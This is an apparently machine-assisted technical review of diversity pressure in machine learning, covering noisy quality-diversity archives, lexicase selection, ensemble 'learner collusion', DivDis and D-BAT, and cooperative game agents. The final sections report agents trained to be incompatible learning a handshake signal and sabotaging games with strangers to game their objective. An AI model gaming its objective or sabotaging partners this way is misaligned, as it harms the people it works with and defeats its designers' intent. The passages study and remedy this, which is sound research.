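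With text, one can easily choose features that a model can change without changing anything important. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts computer programs partly by meaning and partly by complexity, programming style and number of lines. Its archives covered 46.4% more of the possible behaviours than those of an earlier method. Line count is a risky feature, though, because padding a working program with useless lines could move it into another cell of the archive. The archives were still useful, since test suites built from them covered 34% more edge cases.

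### Lucky elites

Noisy measurements can fill an archive with poor candidates even when the descriptor is good. MAP-Elites runs each candidate once and treats the result as permanent. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains that a candidate that was lucky in its only trial can therefore keep out a better one.

Suppose one walking controller covers 10 metres in half of its trials and falls over immediately in the rest, so that it averages 5. Another always covers 7. If the unreliable controller has a lucky first trial, the archive records 10 metres, and the steady one can never replace it. The search also has many chances to record a lucky result, because it keeps making near-copies of the controllers it has stored. If five near-copies are equally unreliable, the probability that at least one covers 10 metres in its first trial is 1 −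 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

Noise can also produce false variety. A controller that behaves differently in each trial lands in different cells, so copies of it can fill several cells and look like several kinds of behaviour. As with the noisy television, the system rewards randomness as if it were discovery.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage on four simulated robot tasks. They ran each archived candidate another 512 times and rebuilt the archive from the median results. In the Walker task, where a two-legged robot starts from a slightly random pose, the rebuilt archive from MAP-Elites was significantly worse than one from a baseline that only generated random controllers.

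One remedy is to run every candidate several times and average the results, but this reduces how many candidates the search can try. With 1,024 trials per generation and eight per candidate, it can test only 128 candidates. Flageat and Cully found that averaging did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites with the smallest number of trials per generation, and that in two tasks it did no better. They suggest that averaging keeps only candidates that are reliable from the start. An early walker that sometimes falls over could have good descendants, but its average score is too low for it to become a parent.

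The methods that worked let unreliable candidates in and tested them again later. *Archive-sampling* retests every archived candidate each generation and updates the averages, so a candidate that got in by luck soon loses its place. Each cell also keeps some reserves, which gives unlucky candidates a second chance. A further version gives newcomers about as many trials as the archived candidates have had, for a fair comparison. These two methods did best on the Ant task, the hardest of the four.

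*Deep-Grid*, an earlier method by Flageat and Cully, doesn't repeat any trials. Each cell holds several candidates, and a newcomer can replace any of them, even one with a higher score. A lucky score therefore doesn't protect a candidate for long, and the descendants of a reliable type gradually fill the cell. However, the method can also lose a candidate whose high score wasn't luck. Deep-Grid was the best method in the other three tasks.

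Because there are now so many methods, *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) divides them into interchangeable parts and recommends one combination, Extract-ME, as a first method to try on any new noisy task. Extract-ME periodically removes the best candidates from the archive and retests them. Guo and colleagues do something similar with language models, which can give different answers to the same input.

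### The stepping-stone objection

As the unsteady walkers illustrate, any feasibility constraint that excludes worthless candidates can also exclude the ancestors of good ones. Novelty search succeeds on deceptive problems because it keeps behaviours that look useless, and a constraint removes some of them before anyone can know what they would have led to.

The game maps support this. In 28 of 42 comparisons, the minimal criterion ended with significantly less diverse playable maps than feasible-infeasible novelty search. Liapis and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of unplayable maps that could have had playable descendants. If unplayable maps separate the playable ones into groups, a search that isn't allowed to pass through unplayable maps can stay in the group where it started.

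Competition on quality can do similar harm without any explicit constraint. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson, 2017) argues that combining novelty with fitness doesn't necessarily preserve the stepping stones that novelty search would find, because competition between candidates can unintentionally remove diversity. MAP-Elites removes diversity within each cell by keeping only the best candidate. *Quality Diversity* tested a version with a second slot in each cell, which a weaker candidate had a 30% chance of taking. When the search used finishing positions, this version made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites in both harder mazes.

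The maze with a missing wall shows that the objection doesn't always hold. A few robots outside the maze might have had successful descendants, but there were so many places to stop outside that exploring them used up the search. A constraint is useful when it removes many behaviours that rarely lead to a good solution. It does more harm when most routes to a good solution pass through failures, as they do when a robot learns to walk.

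Several of the better methods give failing candidates lower priority instead of removing them. Feasible-infeasible novelty search lets unplayable maps breed in a separate population, archive-sampling accepts unreliable walkers until repeated trials show that they are unreliable, and the robot-manipulation method is more likely to select successful parents but does not require them.

### Solving deceptive problems without rewarding diversity

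In *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, Boldi and Spector (2023) question whether deceptive problems need diversity pressure at all. They argue that researchers are wrong to compare quality-diversity methods, as they usually do, with a search that uses only a total score. The descriptor gives the quality-diversity method extra information about what each candidate did, so the method may win because of that information and not because it rewards variety. A fairer comparison would be with a search that has several separate objectives.

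Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tested such a rival. They split the total score into parts and chose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each parent, this method puts the parts in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that are best on the first part, then keeps the best of those on the next, and continues until one candidate is left or the parts run out.

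One test problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of a board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. The problem is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares looks almost perfect but may have little in common with a complete one. Suppose one candidate visits 8 squares in each quarter of the board, for a total of 32, and another visits 16, 2, 3 and 1, for a total of 22. A search that compares only totals always ranks the first higher. Lexicase selection chooses the second whenever it considers the quarter with 16 first. The population therefore keeps candidates with different strengths, although the score does not explicitly reward difference.

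Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, running each ten times with the same number of candidates. Lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when the score was split into 16 or 64 parts. In a deceptive maze that rewarded progress towards the goal, lexicase selection with several parts reached the goal faster than MAP-Elites did. With only one part, which makes it ordinary goal-directed search, it never reached the goal. Lexicase selection also had the higher QD-score on both problems, even though MAP-Elites directly optimises that score.

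Boldi and colleagues split the score by region of the board or maze. Rewarding robots separately for progress in each region resembles rewarding them for going to different places, so this split may have reintroduced diversity pressure. They therefore also split the maze score by time, with separate totals for different stages of the trial, and this worked about as well on the deceptive maze.

Splitting the score did not work as well when variety was the goal. In another version of the maze, the aim was to find robots that reached as many places as possible while using little energy. A robot could get the best possible score by standing still, so the objective did not reward exploration. Splitting the score by region still produced good coverage, better than MAP-Elites, but splitting it by time could leave much of the maze unexplored. Boldi and colleagues concluded that quality-diversity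 methods are generally better at exploring when a problem isn't deceptive.

These experiments cover two kinds of problem and don't compare lexicase selection with novelty search. Lexicase selection also needs a score that divides into useful parts. Lehman and Stanley warned in 2011 that deception can still affect searches with several objectives, and that splitting one objective into several can make a problem harder as well as easier.

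The two approaches may also be more similar than the argument implies. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats quality-diversity search as a problem with many objectives, since filling a grid means finding the best candidate for each cell. On that view, dividing behaviour into cells and dividing the score into parts involve much the same decision about which differences matter.

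## Ensembles trained to disagree, 1995 to 2026

An archive of behaviours keeps its candidates separate, so a bad one doesn't make the others worse. An ensemble combines its members' predictions into one, which is traditionally thought to improve when the members make different errors.

The idea worked well for decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of simple tests. *Bagging* trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, and a *random forest* also restricts which features each tree can use. Both techniques make the individual trees worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that bagged trees still generally beat single trees, and that random forests generally beat bagged trees.

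### From an identity to a training objective

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, also known as the *ambiguity decomposition*, takes only a few lines to derive. Let *y* be the true value, *fⱼ* the prediction of member *j*, and *f̄* the average of all the members' predictions. A member's error splits into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

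Squaring both sides gives

(fⱼ − y)² = (fⱼ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

Now take the average over all members. The deviations fⱼ − f̄ average zero, because f̄ is the mean of the predictions, so the last term disappears:

average member error = diversity + ensemble error

Diversity here is the average of (fⱼ − f̄)². For squared error, ensemble error = average member error − diversity. Since diversity is never negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average of its members' errors.

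*Negative correlation learning*, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao published in 1999, trains all the networks in an ensemble together and adds a penalty to each one's squared error. The penalty is the deviation of the network's prediction fⱼ from the ensemble's prediction f̄, multiplied by the sum of the other networks' deviations. Because all the deviations sum to zero, the others add up to minus the network's own, and the penalty equals −(fⱼ − f̄)². Subtracting this squared distance from the error rewards each network for being far from the ensemble's prediction.

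Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write this kind of objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, in a general form:

objective = average member error − β × diversity

The number β is a diversity weight, like λ in earlier sections. In *independent training* (β = 0), each member minimises only its own error. In *joint training* (β = 1), the objective is exactly the ensemble's error, by the identity above. Joint training is appealing because the designer will ultimately measure the ensemble's error.

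### Learner collusion

Suppose the target is 5 and both members of an ensemble predict 5. If one moves to 8 and the other to 2, their average is still 5.

| Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 and 3 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

Diversity rises from 0 to 9, although the ensemble's prediction is unchanged and both members have become worse. Jeffares and colleagues call this *learner collusion*. Ordinary training can push the networks' predictions in opposite directions without any intent to cheat.

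Whether anything stops this depends on β. If the two members move away from 5 by an amount *c* in opposite directions, their average error and their diversity both equal c², so the objective is (1 − β)c². Below β = 1, any shift raises the objective, so the best solution is not to shift. At β = 1, the objective is zero however large the shift. Predictions of 8 and 2 then score the same as 5 and 5, and joint training neither pushes the members apart nor pulls them back. Above β = 1, larger shifts always lower the objective, so it has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues proved that the objective also has no minimum above β = 1 for a broad class of loss functions.

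Shifts that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. In the last row of the table, the members predict 8 and 3 for a new example whose true value is also 5. The ensemble then predicts 5.5, with a squared error of 0.25. If both members had stayed close to 5, the ensemble's accuracy would not depend on two large errors cancelling.

### How the researchers isolated the effect

To test whether this happens in practice, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four prediction tasks, including forecasting air temperatures and predicting how well Facebook posts would perform. They raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and looked for the expected signs of collusion.

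If members can inflate their diversity without penalty, that diversity should grow far too large for the task. Consistent with this, diversity on test data stayed low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

Next they removed the simplest kind of collusion, in which a member always predicts too high or too low by the same amount. They calculated each member's average offset from the ensemble and subtracted it, which doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. In the example, this turns 8 and 2 back into 5 and 5. At β = 1, the correction typically removed about half of the measured diversity. The rest may have been genuine or may have come from shifts that varied between inputs, which this correction cannot remove.

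An ensemble whose members rely on each other's errors should also do badly when some members are missing. Without the member that predicts 2, the example ensemble predicts 8 and its squared error rises from 0 to 9. The researchers removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random and repeated this 100 times for each ensemble. The error rose steeply for ensembles trained near β = 1 and hardly at all for the others.

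They then measured how much rewarding diversity hurt performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. Classifiers output probabilities instead of single numbers, so diversity here means the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. Independent training did better with all eight types of network, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The table shows the results for five of them.

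| Type of network | Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Collusion may not explain the whole difference. The tests that isolated it used small networks predicting numbers, not large image classifiers. On a smaller image task, jointly trained ensembles had a wider gap between training and test error, as expected under collusion, but they also learned more slowly. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the two parts of the objective conflict. Collusion also doesn't always do harm. On the Facebook task, diversity became excessive, yet test error barely changed. The researchers think that one feature held almost all the useful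 information, so genuine diversity could add little.

They also tried to prevent collusion by leaving random members out of each training batch, so that members could not consistently cancel each other's shifts. This reduced the inflated diversity, but each member also trained on less data and became weaker, which negated the benefit. Lowering β was more promising. Ensembles of simple image networks had their lowest test loss at β values between 0 and 1.

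### Small networks gain and large ones lose

Abe and colleagues asked whether milder pressure helps, and whether the answer depends on the size of the networks. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four different measures of diversity:

- how much the members' probabilities for the correct class vary
- how far each member's prediction is from the average of the others
- how much more uncertain the averaged prediction is than the members are individually
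- the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss

They could reward or penalise each of these by an adjustable amount. The results for small and large networks were almost opposite.

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding diversity | Helped 73% of 86 ensembles | Harmed 61% of 134 ensembles, with no significant change in another 29% |
| Penalising diversity | Harmed 56% of 82 ensembles and helped 4% | Similar or better accuracy in 74% of 149 ensembles |

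On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with no reward or penalty for diversity. Rewarding diversity, measured as the gap in loss, lowered accuracy to 71.10% at a strength equivalent to β = 0.5 and to 70.16% at β = 0.9. A small penalty on diversity barely changed it (71.37%). The drop of 1.3 points at β = 0.9 is much smaller than the 5.4 points that Jeffares and colleagues measured for the same type of network at β = 1. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of members, but the contrast fits the idea that collusion begins near β = 1. The smaller drops at lower values would then need another explanation.

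According to Abe and colleagues, the cause is that large classifiers are already right and confident about most images. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the averaged probability, which here is about 0.02. The members can differ noticeably only if one becomes less confident. If it drops to 0.58, the other can rise only to 1, so the average is at most 0.79 and the loss rises to about 0.24 or more.

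Disagreement does less harm when both members are wrong. Suppose there are two classes and both members give the correct one a probability of 0.4. If one member moves to 0.8 and the other to 0.3, the average rises to 0.55 and the ensemble chooses correctly.

A designer would want to encourage disagreement only on the images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which images those are. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which rewarded ensembles disagreed most. This was true for small networks too, but they make more mistakes and less confident predictions, so disagreement has more to correct.

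Two further results support this explanation. Large regression networks could benefit from a reward for diversity, because nothing limits how far one member's prediction can move to offset another's. The reward also harmed large classifiers less when the researchers trained them with a loss that discourages confident predictions. The regression result does not justify full joint training, because unlimited predictions also make collusion easy.

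### Choosing better members or more varied ones

Combining different types of network can also provide diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles of four from 304 independently trained networks, choosing members of similar quality for each ensemble. When average member quality was the same, ensembles that mixed types did slightly better than ensembles of a single type.

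Choosing better networks helped far more, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions. The best ensembles were therefore among the least diverse. For random forests, however, the most diverse forest was the best. As the researchers made ResNets gradually wider and deeper, the ensembles at first became both better and more diverse. Past a certain size, they kept improving but became less diverse.

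So the old belief holds for weak models but is not a good guide for strong ones. The alternative is to use stronger networks, which usually take more computing power to train. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could encourage people to train larger models instead of reusing the ones they have.

### Dropping the pressure

Setting β to 0 removes the diversity pressure. The members of a standard *deep ensemble* have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. No member's loss depends on another's predictions, so training cannot produce shifts that cancel, and there is no diversity weight to tune. Abe and colleagues describe deep ensembles as the standard that few methods for adding diversity have beaten by more than a modest amount.

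Random starting points don't guarantee variety, though. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process linked data, such as the atoms in a molecule. Independently trained members learned such similar functions that the ensemble's predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of a single member. This is a problem for anyone who uses disagreement to detect when the ensemble is unsure.

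Adding diversity to an ensemble doesn't necessarily improve it, even when it has little. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) examined ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Giving the models more widely scattered starting weights made their outputs more diverse but didn't improve the ensembles.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, used the ensemble's error to decide when to stop training, but did not train the networks on it. They stopped all the networks when the ensemble's error on held-out data stopped falling, whereas designers normally stop each network when its own error stops falling. A member can then continue to train after it has begun to fit quirks of its training data, as long as averaging the members' predictions removes most of the damage. They applied the same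 principle to *temperature*, a number that makes predicted probabilities more or less confident, and to a setting that limits the size of the networks' weights.

Across image, graph, text and tabular tasks, choosing these settings jointly generally matched or beat choosing them separately for each member. The benefit was clearest for stopping time and temperature. Tuning a few shared settings gives the members far less room for shifts that cancel out than training all their weights on a shared error does.

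### A success for joint training in 2026

The main recent challenge to the collusion explanation comes from research on brain recordings. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) tried to identify speech sounds, words and digits from magnetic signals measured outside the head. A single recording is very noisy, so researchers combine many recordings of the same sound or word. In the new method, the same network processes each recording separately and produces *logits*, the raw scores that it would normally convert into probabilities. Training averages these logits and computes the loss only on the average.

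This is joint training in form, and it was the best method in six of seven tests. With 100 recordings of each speech sound, it reached 64.1% accuracy, counting all sounds equally. Averaging the recordings before giving them to the network reached 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the predicted probabilities afterwards reached only 11.3%. Özdogan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a recording in ordinary training loses influence once the network classifies it well on its own, whereas here it keeps its influence until the group's average prediction is confident.

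They argue that the result calls into question recent explanations of why joint training of ensembles fails. The evidence against collusion is weaker than they suggest, because their system has only one network. In a real ensemble, one member can learn to predict 3 too high while another learns to predict 3 too low. A single network that treats its recordings as interchangeable cannot give each one a permanent offset. The experiment may therefore show that joint training works when the members share all their weights, which would be consistent with the collusion explanation.

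The comparison with separate training also changed two things at once, since one method averaged logits during training and the other averaged probabilities afterwards. The new method lost only one test, in which a person imagined digits instead of listening to speech. Training on single recordings scored 52.6% there, against 41.8% for the new method.

### Disagreement when the labels leave a choice

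All these ensembles average their members' predictions. Disagreement can have a different purpose when the training data support more than one rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses only the background labels every photograph correctly. Training several networks independently doesn't help much, because they all tend to learn the simplest rule.

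Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs, or *heads*. The heads must all classify the labelled photographs correctly but disagree on a separate set of unlabelled photographs. Ideally, one head then classifies by background and another by animal. Somebody labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that gets them right. Since only one head makes the final prediction, another head's opposite errors cannot cancel out a bad head's errors.

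The reward for disagreement still has degenerate solutions. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and background, and one head already classifies them by background.

| What the other head does with the unlabelled photographs | Disagreements with the background head |
|---|---|
| Classifies by animal | 50 |
| Gives the opposite of the background head's answer | 100 |
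| Always answers "cow" | 50 |

Always giving the opposite answer maximises disagreement, but that answer still depends entirely on the background. A flexible network that can tell the two sets of photographs apart can do this and still fit the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise *mutual information* instead, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If one head always gives the opposite answer, each answer fully reveals the other, so this solution scores badly. Classifying by animal scores well because, in this balanced set, the animal reveals nothing about the background. Always answering "cow" also reveals nothing, so an extra penalty keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix.

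Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a set of bird photographs in which all the labelled waterbirds appeared over water and all the labelled landbirds over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background was hardest, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Choosing the ordinary ensemble's best member in the same way as DivDis raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the members to differ.

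DivDis's advantage was less consistent on photographs of faces. When researchers tuned each method using labels for the groups it might fail on, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group and a rival method reached 81.1%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, the rival fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers from the first on unlabelled data. In one test, each handwritten digit had a fixed colour during training and a random colour afterwards. Normal training reached 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT networks reached 90.2%.

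D-BAT also raised cancer detection from 80.3% to 93.1% on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data. It reached 88.8% when its unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. On images of everyday objects in different visual styles, where the training data didn't support such a clear-cut false rule, the gain was within the margin of error.

D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar images when the networks' predictions are averaged. Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles on pictures of things they had not learned to classify. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar images, D-BAT was slightly less accurate, at 91.2% against 92%.

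*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses the same principle to recognise unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. Its ensemble is a set of small heads on one fixed network, which saves computing power. All the heads receive the same features and labels, so ordinary training can make them nearly identical. The method therefore rewards them for agreeing on familiar data and disagreeing on other data.

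### When disagreement finds the right rule

The amount of disagreement that identifies the right rule depends on the unlabelled data. In the balanced set of 100 photographs, the animal classifier and the background classifier disagree on half. If the set contained only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two would disagree on every photograph. D-BAT maximises disagreement, so it would find the animal rule in the second set. DivDis favours independent answers, so it would reject that rule there, because each classifier's answer would always be the opposite of the other's.

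*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proved for a simple two-dimensional problem that the performance of D-BAT and DivDis depends on the unlabelled data, and confirmed this with images. D-BAT did best when the misleading rule was always wrong on the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when the rule was right half the time. In the simple problem, D-BAT learned the reverse of the misleading rule when that rule was right half the time. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from the mix that suited it, and changing the diversity weight or training more classifiers didn't restore the lost accuracy.

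They also proved that a varied set of classifiers need not contain a good one. Suppose the right answer for each of two test images is "yes", and three classifiers answer "no, no", "yes, no" and "no, yes". Any two of them agree on at most one image, but none gets more than one right. When the number of images *n* is 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2, there is a similar set of 2n − 1 classifiers. No two of them agree on more than half of the images, and none does better than guessing.

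DivDis and D-BAT can still succeed with two classifiers because neural networks learn some kinds of rule much more easily than others, so the choice of network matters a great deal. On two image collections, Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best network and the second best, and no network was best on both. Training more classifiers with the second-best network didn't close the gap. On the bird photographs, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the hardest combination with two, three, four or five classifiers.

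The best network can change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data and ran D-BAT with two types of network. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

One of their suggestions is to estimate how often the misleading rule fails on the unlabelled data and combine the two measures of disagreement accordingly. The estimate requires some knowledge of which rule is misleading, and a designer who had that knowledge would need the method less.

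## Game-playing partners rewarded for being incompatible, 2022 to 2026

DivDis and D-BAT reward classifiers for giving different answers to the same photograph. Researchers have tried a stronger form of disagreement with agents that play cooperative games, rewarding them for playing badly together.

Researchers in this area want to train an agent that can cooperate with strangers. In a cooperative game all players share one score, and the usual training method is *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies settle on a *convention*, an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. The agent can then score badly with a partner that uses a different convention. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*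 (2019) describes a test in which separately trained agents scored 20 to 22 points out of 25 in self-play, but only 0 to 5 when paired with one another.

Many researchers therefore first generate a varied set of partners, then train the final agent with all of them. They reward diversity in the first stage because the final agent gets no practice with conventions that none of its partners use.

### Self-play and cross-play

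A team's *self-play score* is what its members earn with the partners they trained with, and its *cross-play score* is what they earn with players from a separately trained team. If one team always passes on the left and another always passes on the right, both have perfect self-play scores, but their players collide in cross-play. When the players have different roles, researchers average the scores of the two possible mixed pairings.

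A large gap between the two scores suggests that a team depends on a private convention. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this measure is reliable when all the teams come from one research group's program. They built 22 versions of Other-Play, a method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. The versions differed in technical details, and eleven played the cooperative game Yokai well enough to compare. Teams from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and teams from separate training runs of the same version averaged 4.89, so the usual test gave a fair result.

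Other-Play doesn't reward a low cross-play score, however. The measure is much easier to fool once agents can earn something by lowering it.

### Two routes through one kitchen

Rewarding partners for choosing different actions is an obvious way to make them varied, but it can produce differences that don't affect how they cooperate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks carry onions to a pot, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Two teams might divide these jobs in the same way but walk around the kitchen by different routes. They would be entirely different on a measure that compares actions, even though a cook from either team could join the other without lowering the score. Practising with both teams would therefore teach the final agent little more than practising with one.

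Sarkar and colleagues also built a small game to show what this does to training. Two players each move left or right three times without seeing the other's moves. They earn one reward if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left, which happens in a quarter of random games. The other reward requires one exact sequence of six moves, which happens in one of 64 random games. When the researchers rewarded two teams for differences in their actions, both almost always settled on the first, easier solution. Many different sequences lead to it, so the teams' actions could differ even though they had found the same solution.

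### Rewarding incompatibility

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, used the game's own score to measure difference, an idea they had first presented at a workshop in 2022. Their method, LIPO, rewards a team for doing well in self-play and badly in cross-play:

total = self-play score − λ × cross-play score

This is the usual weighted sum, with incompatibility as the measure of diversity. The two kitchen teams would get no credit for their different routes, because they work well together. In the left-right game with λ = 1, a second team that copied the easy solution would gain its reward in self-play and lose the same amount in cross-play, for a total of zero, while the hard solution would keep its full value. Sarkar and colleagues trained a second team this way, and it consistently found the hard solution.

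Charakorn and colleagues report that LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods in several cooperative games. Agents trained with LIPO's partners were also more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

The measure can favour an incomplete set of partners even without any cheating. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a grid game in which a complete set has one partner for each of four corners. An incomplete set has two partners for each of two corners and none for the other two. LIPO's objective is 36 − 48λ for the complete set and 40 − 40λ for the incomplete set, so the incomplete set scores higher at every positive λ.

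### Recognition signals and sabotage

A more serious failure occurs when a team's behaviour depends on whether it is playing with a stranger. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal that reveals this a *handshake*, and describe one in Overcooked:

1. A cook puts a dish in an odd place at the start of the game.
2. A partner from the same team picks it up. Both then cook normally, having lost very little time.
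3. A stranger leaves the dish there and carries on fetching onions.
4. If the dish stays where it is, the cook ruins the game, for example by doing nothing from then on.

Training reinforces whatever lowers the cross-play score without greatly reducing the self-play score. A partner from the same team always picks up the dish, so the cook's response to an untouched dish doesn't affect the self-play score and is determined only by the cross-play term.

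Some invented scores show how strong the incentive is. Suppose one team already exists and the designer trains another with λ = 0.5.

| New team | Self-play | Cross-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the old strategy and cooperates with anyone | 100 | 90 | 55 |
| Uses a different strategy | 95 | 40 | 75 |
| Uses the old strategy with a handshake and sabotage | 98 | 0 | 98 |

The saboteurs get the highest total even though they cook in the same way as the existing team. Lowering λ hardly helps, because the saboteurs still beat the cooperative team whenever λ exceeds about 0.02. They beat the team with a different strategy at any λ, since they do better on both scores.

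Agents that sabotage the game also make poor training partners. Once a partner starts sabotaging, the final agent's score stays low whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. In Hanabi, sabotaging agents play cards that don't fit, which ends the game early. A designer could penalise that, but the penalty wouldn't stop agents in a cooking game from standing idle.

### Disguising the partner in Hanabi

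In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) wanted partners that were strong, varied and also "reasonable", which meant that they don't sabotage, don't depend on arbitrary labels such as card colours, and do only gradually worse with unfamiliar players. They say that earlier methods didn't produce partners that were strong, varied and reasonable at once.

The ADVERSITY training method relies on the fact that Hanabi players can't see their own cards. A stranger may give a hint that a player's usual partner would not have given for the player's actual hand. If the usual partner would have given that hint for some other possible hand, ADVERSITY trains the player as though it held that hand. The player's observations could then equally have come from self-play or cross-play, so the player can't use them to decide when to sabotage the game.

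Sarkar and colleagues describe the technique as very effective in Hanabi, but object that it depends on hidden information. Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, so if an untouched dish never occurs in self-play, no hidden fact could make it look normal. They add that ADVERSITY needs privileged access to the game's simulator.

### Switching to self-play without notice

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, makes the untouched dish a normal part of self-play by adding practice games called *mixed-play*. In each game, the program picks a random moment. Until then, it chooses each player's moves at random from either the new team or the existing team most compatible with it. After that, the new team controls both players, and their rewards count towards its training.

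Nothing marks the switch. An untouched dish may mean that the partner is a stranger, or that the usual partner has just taken over. In the second case, a cook that stops working loses reward. The complete objective is

total = self-play score − λ × cross-play score + mixed-play weight × mixed-play score

The researchers tested this in a game where two players stand on a line with five positions. In each of two rounds, both must move one or two positions, and they score by landing on the same position. A perfect score is 2, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers first trained one team with ordinary self-play, then a second with different mixed-play weights.

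| Mixed-play weight | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player left the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second team looked the most different from the first, but partly because it stepped off the line. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed this sabotage and gave perfect self-play. At a weight of 1, the second team played exactly like the first in 24% of games, so mixed-play had begun to remove real variety.

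In another test of CoMeDi, 25 people played Overcooked with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks easily get in each other's way. An agent that had trained with eight CoMeDi partners scored 3.68 on average. The average was 2.48 for an agent whose eight partners had trained without mixed-play, 2.24 for one whose partners had earned rewards for different actions, and 2.08 for one trained by plain self-play. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

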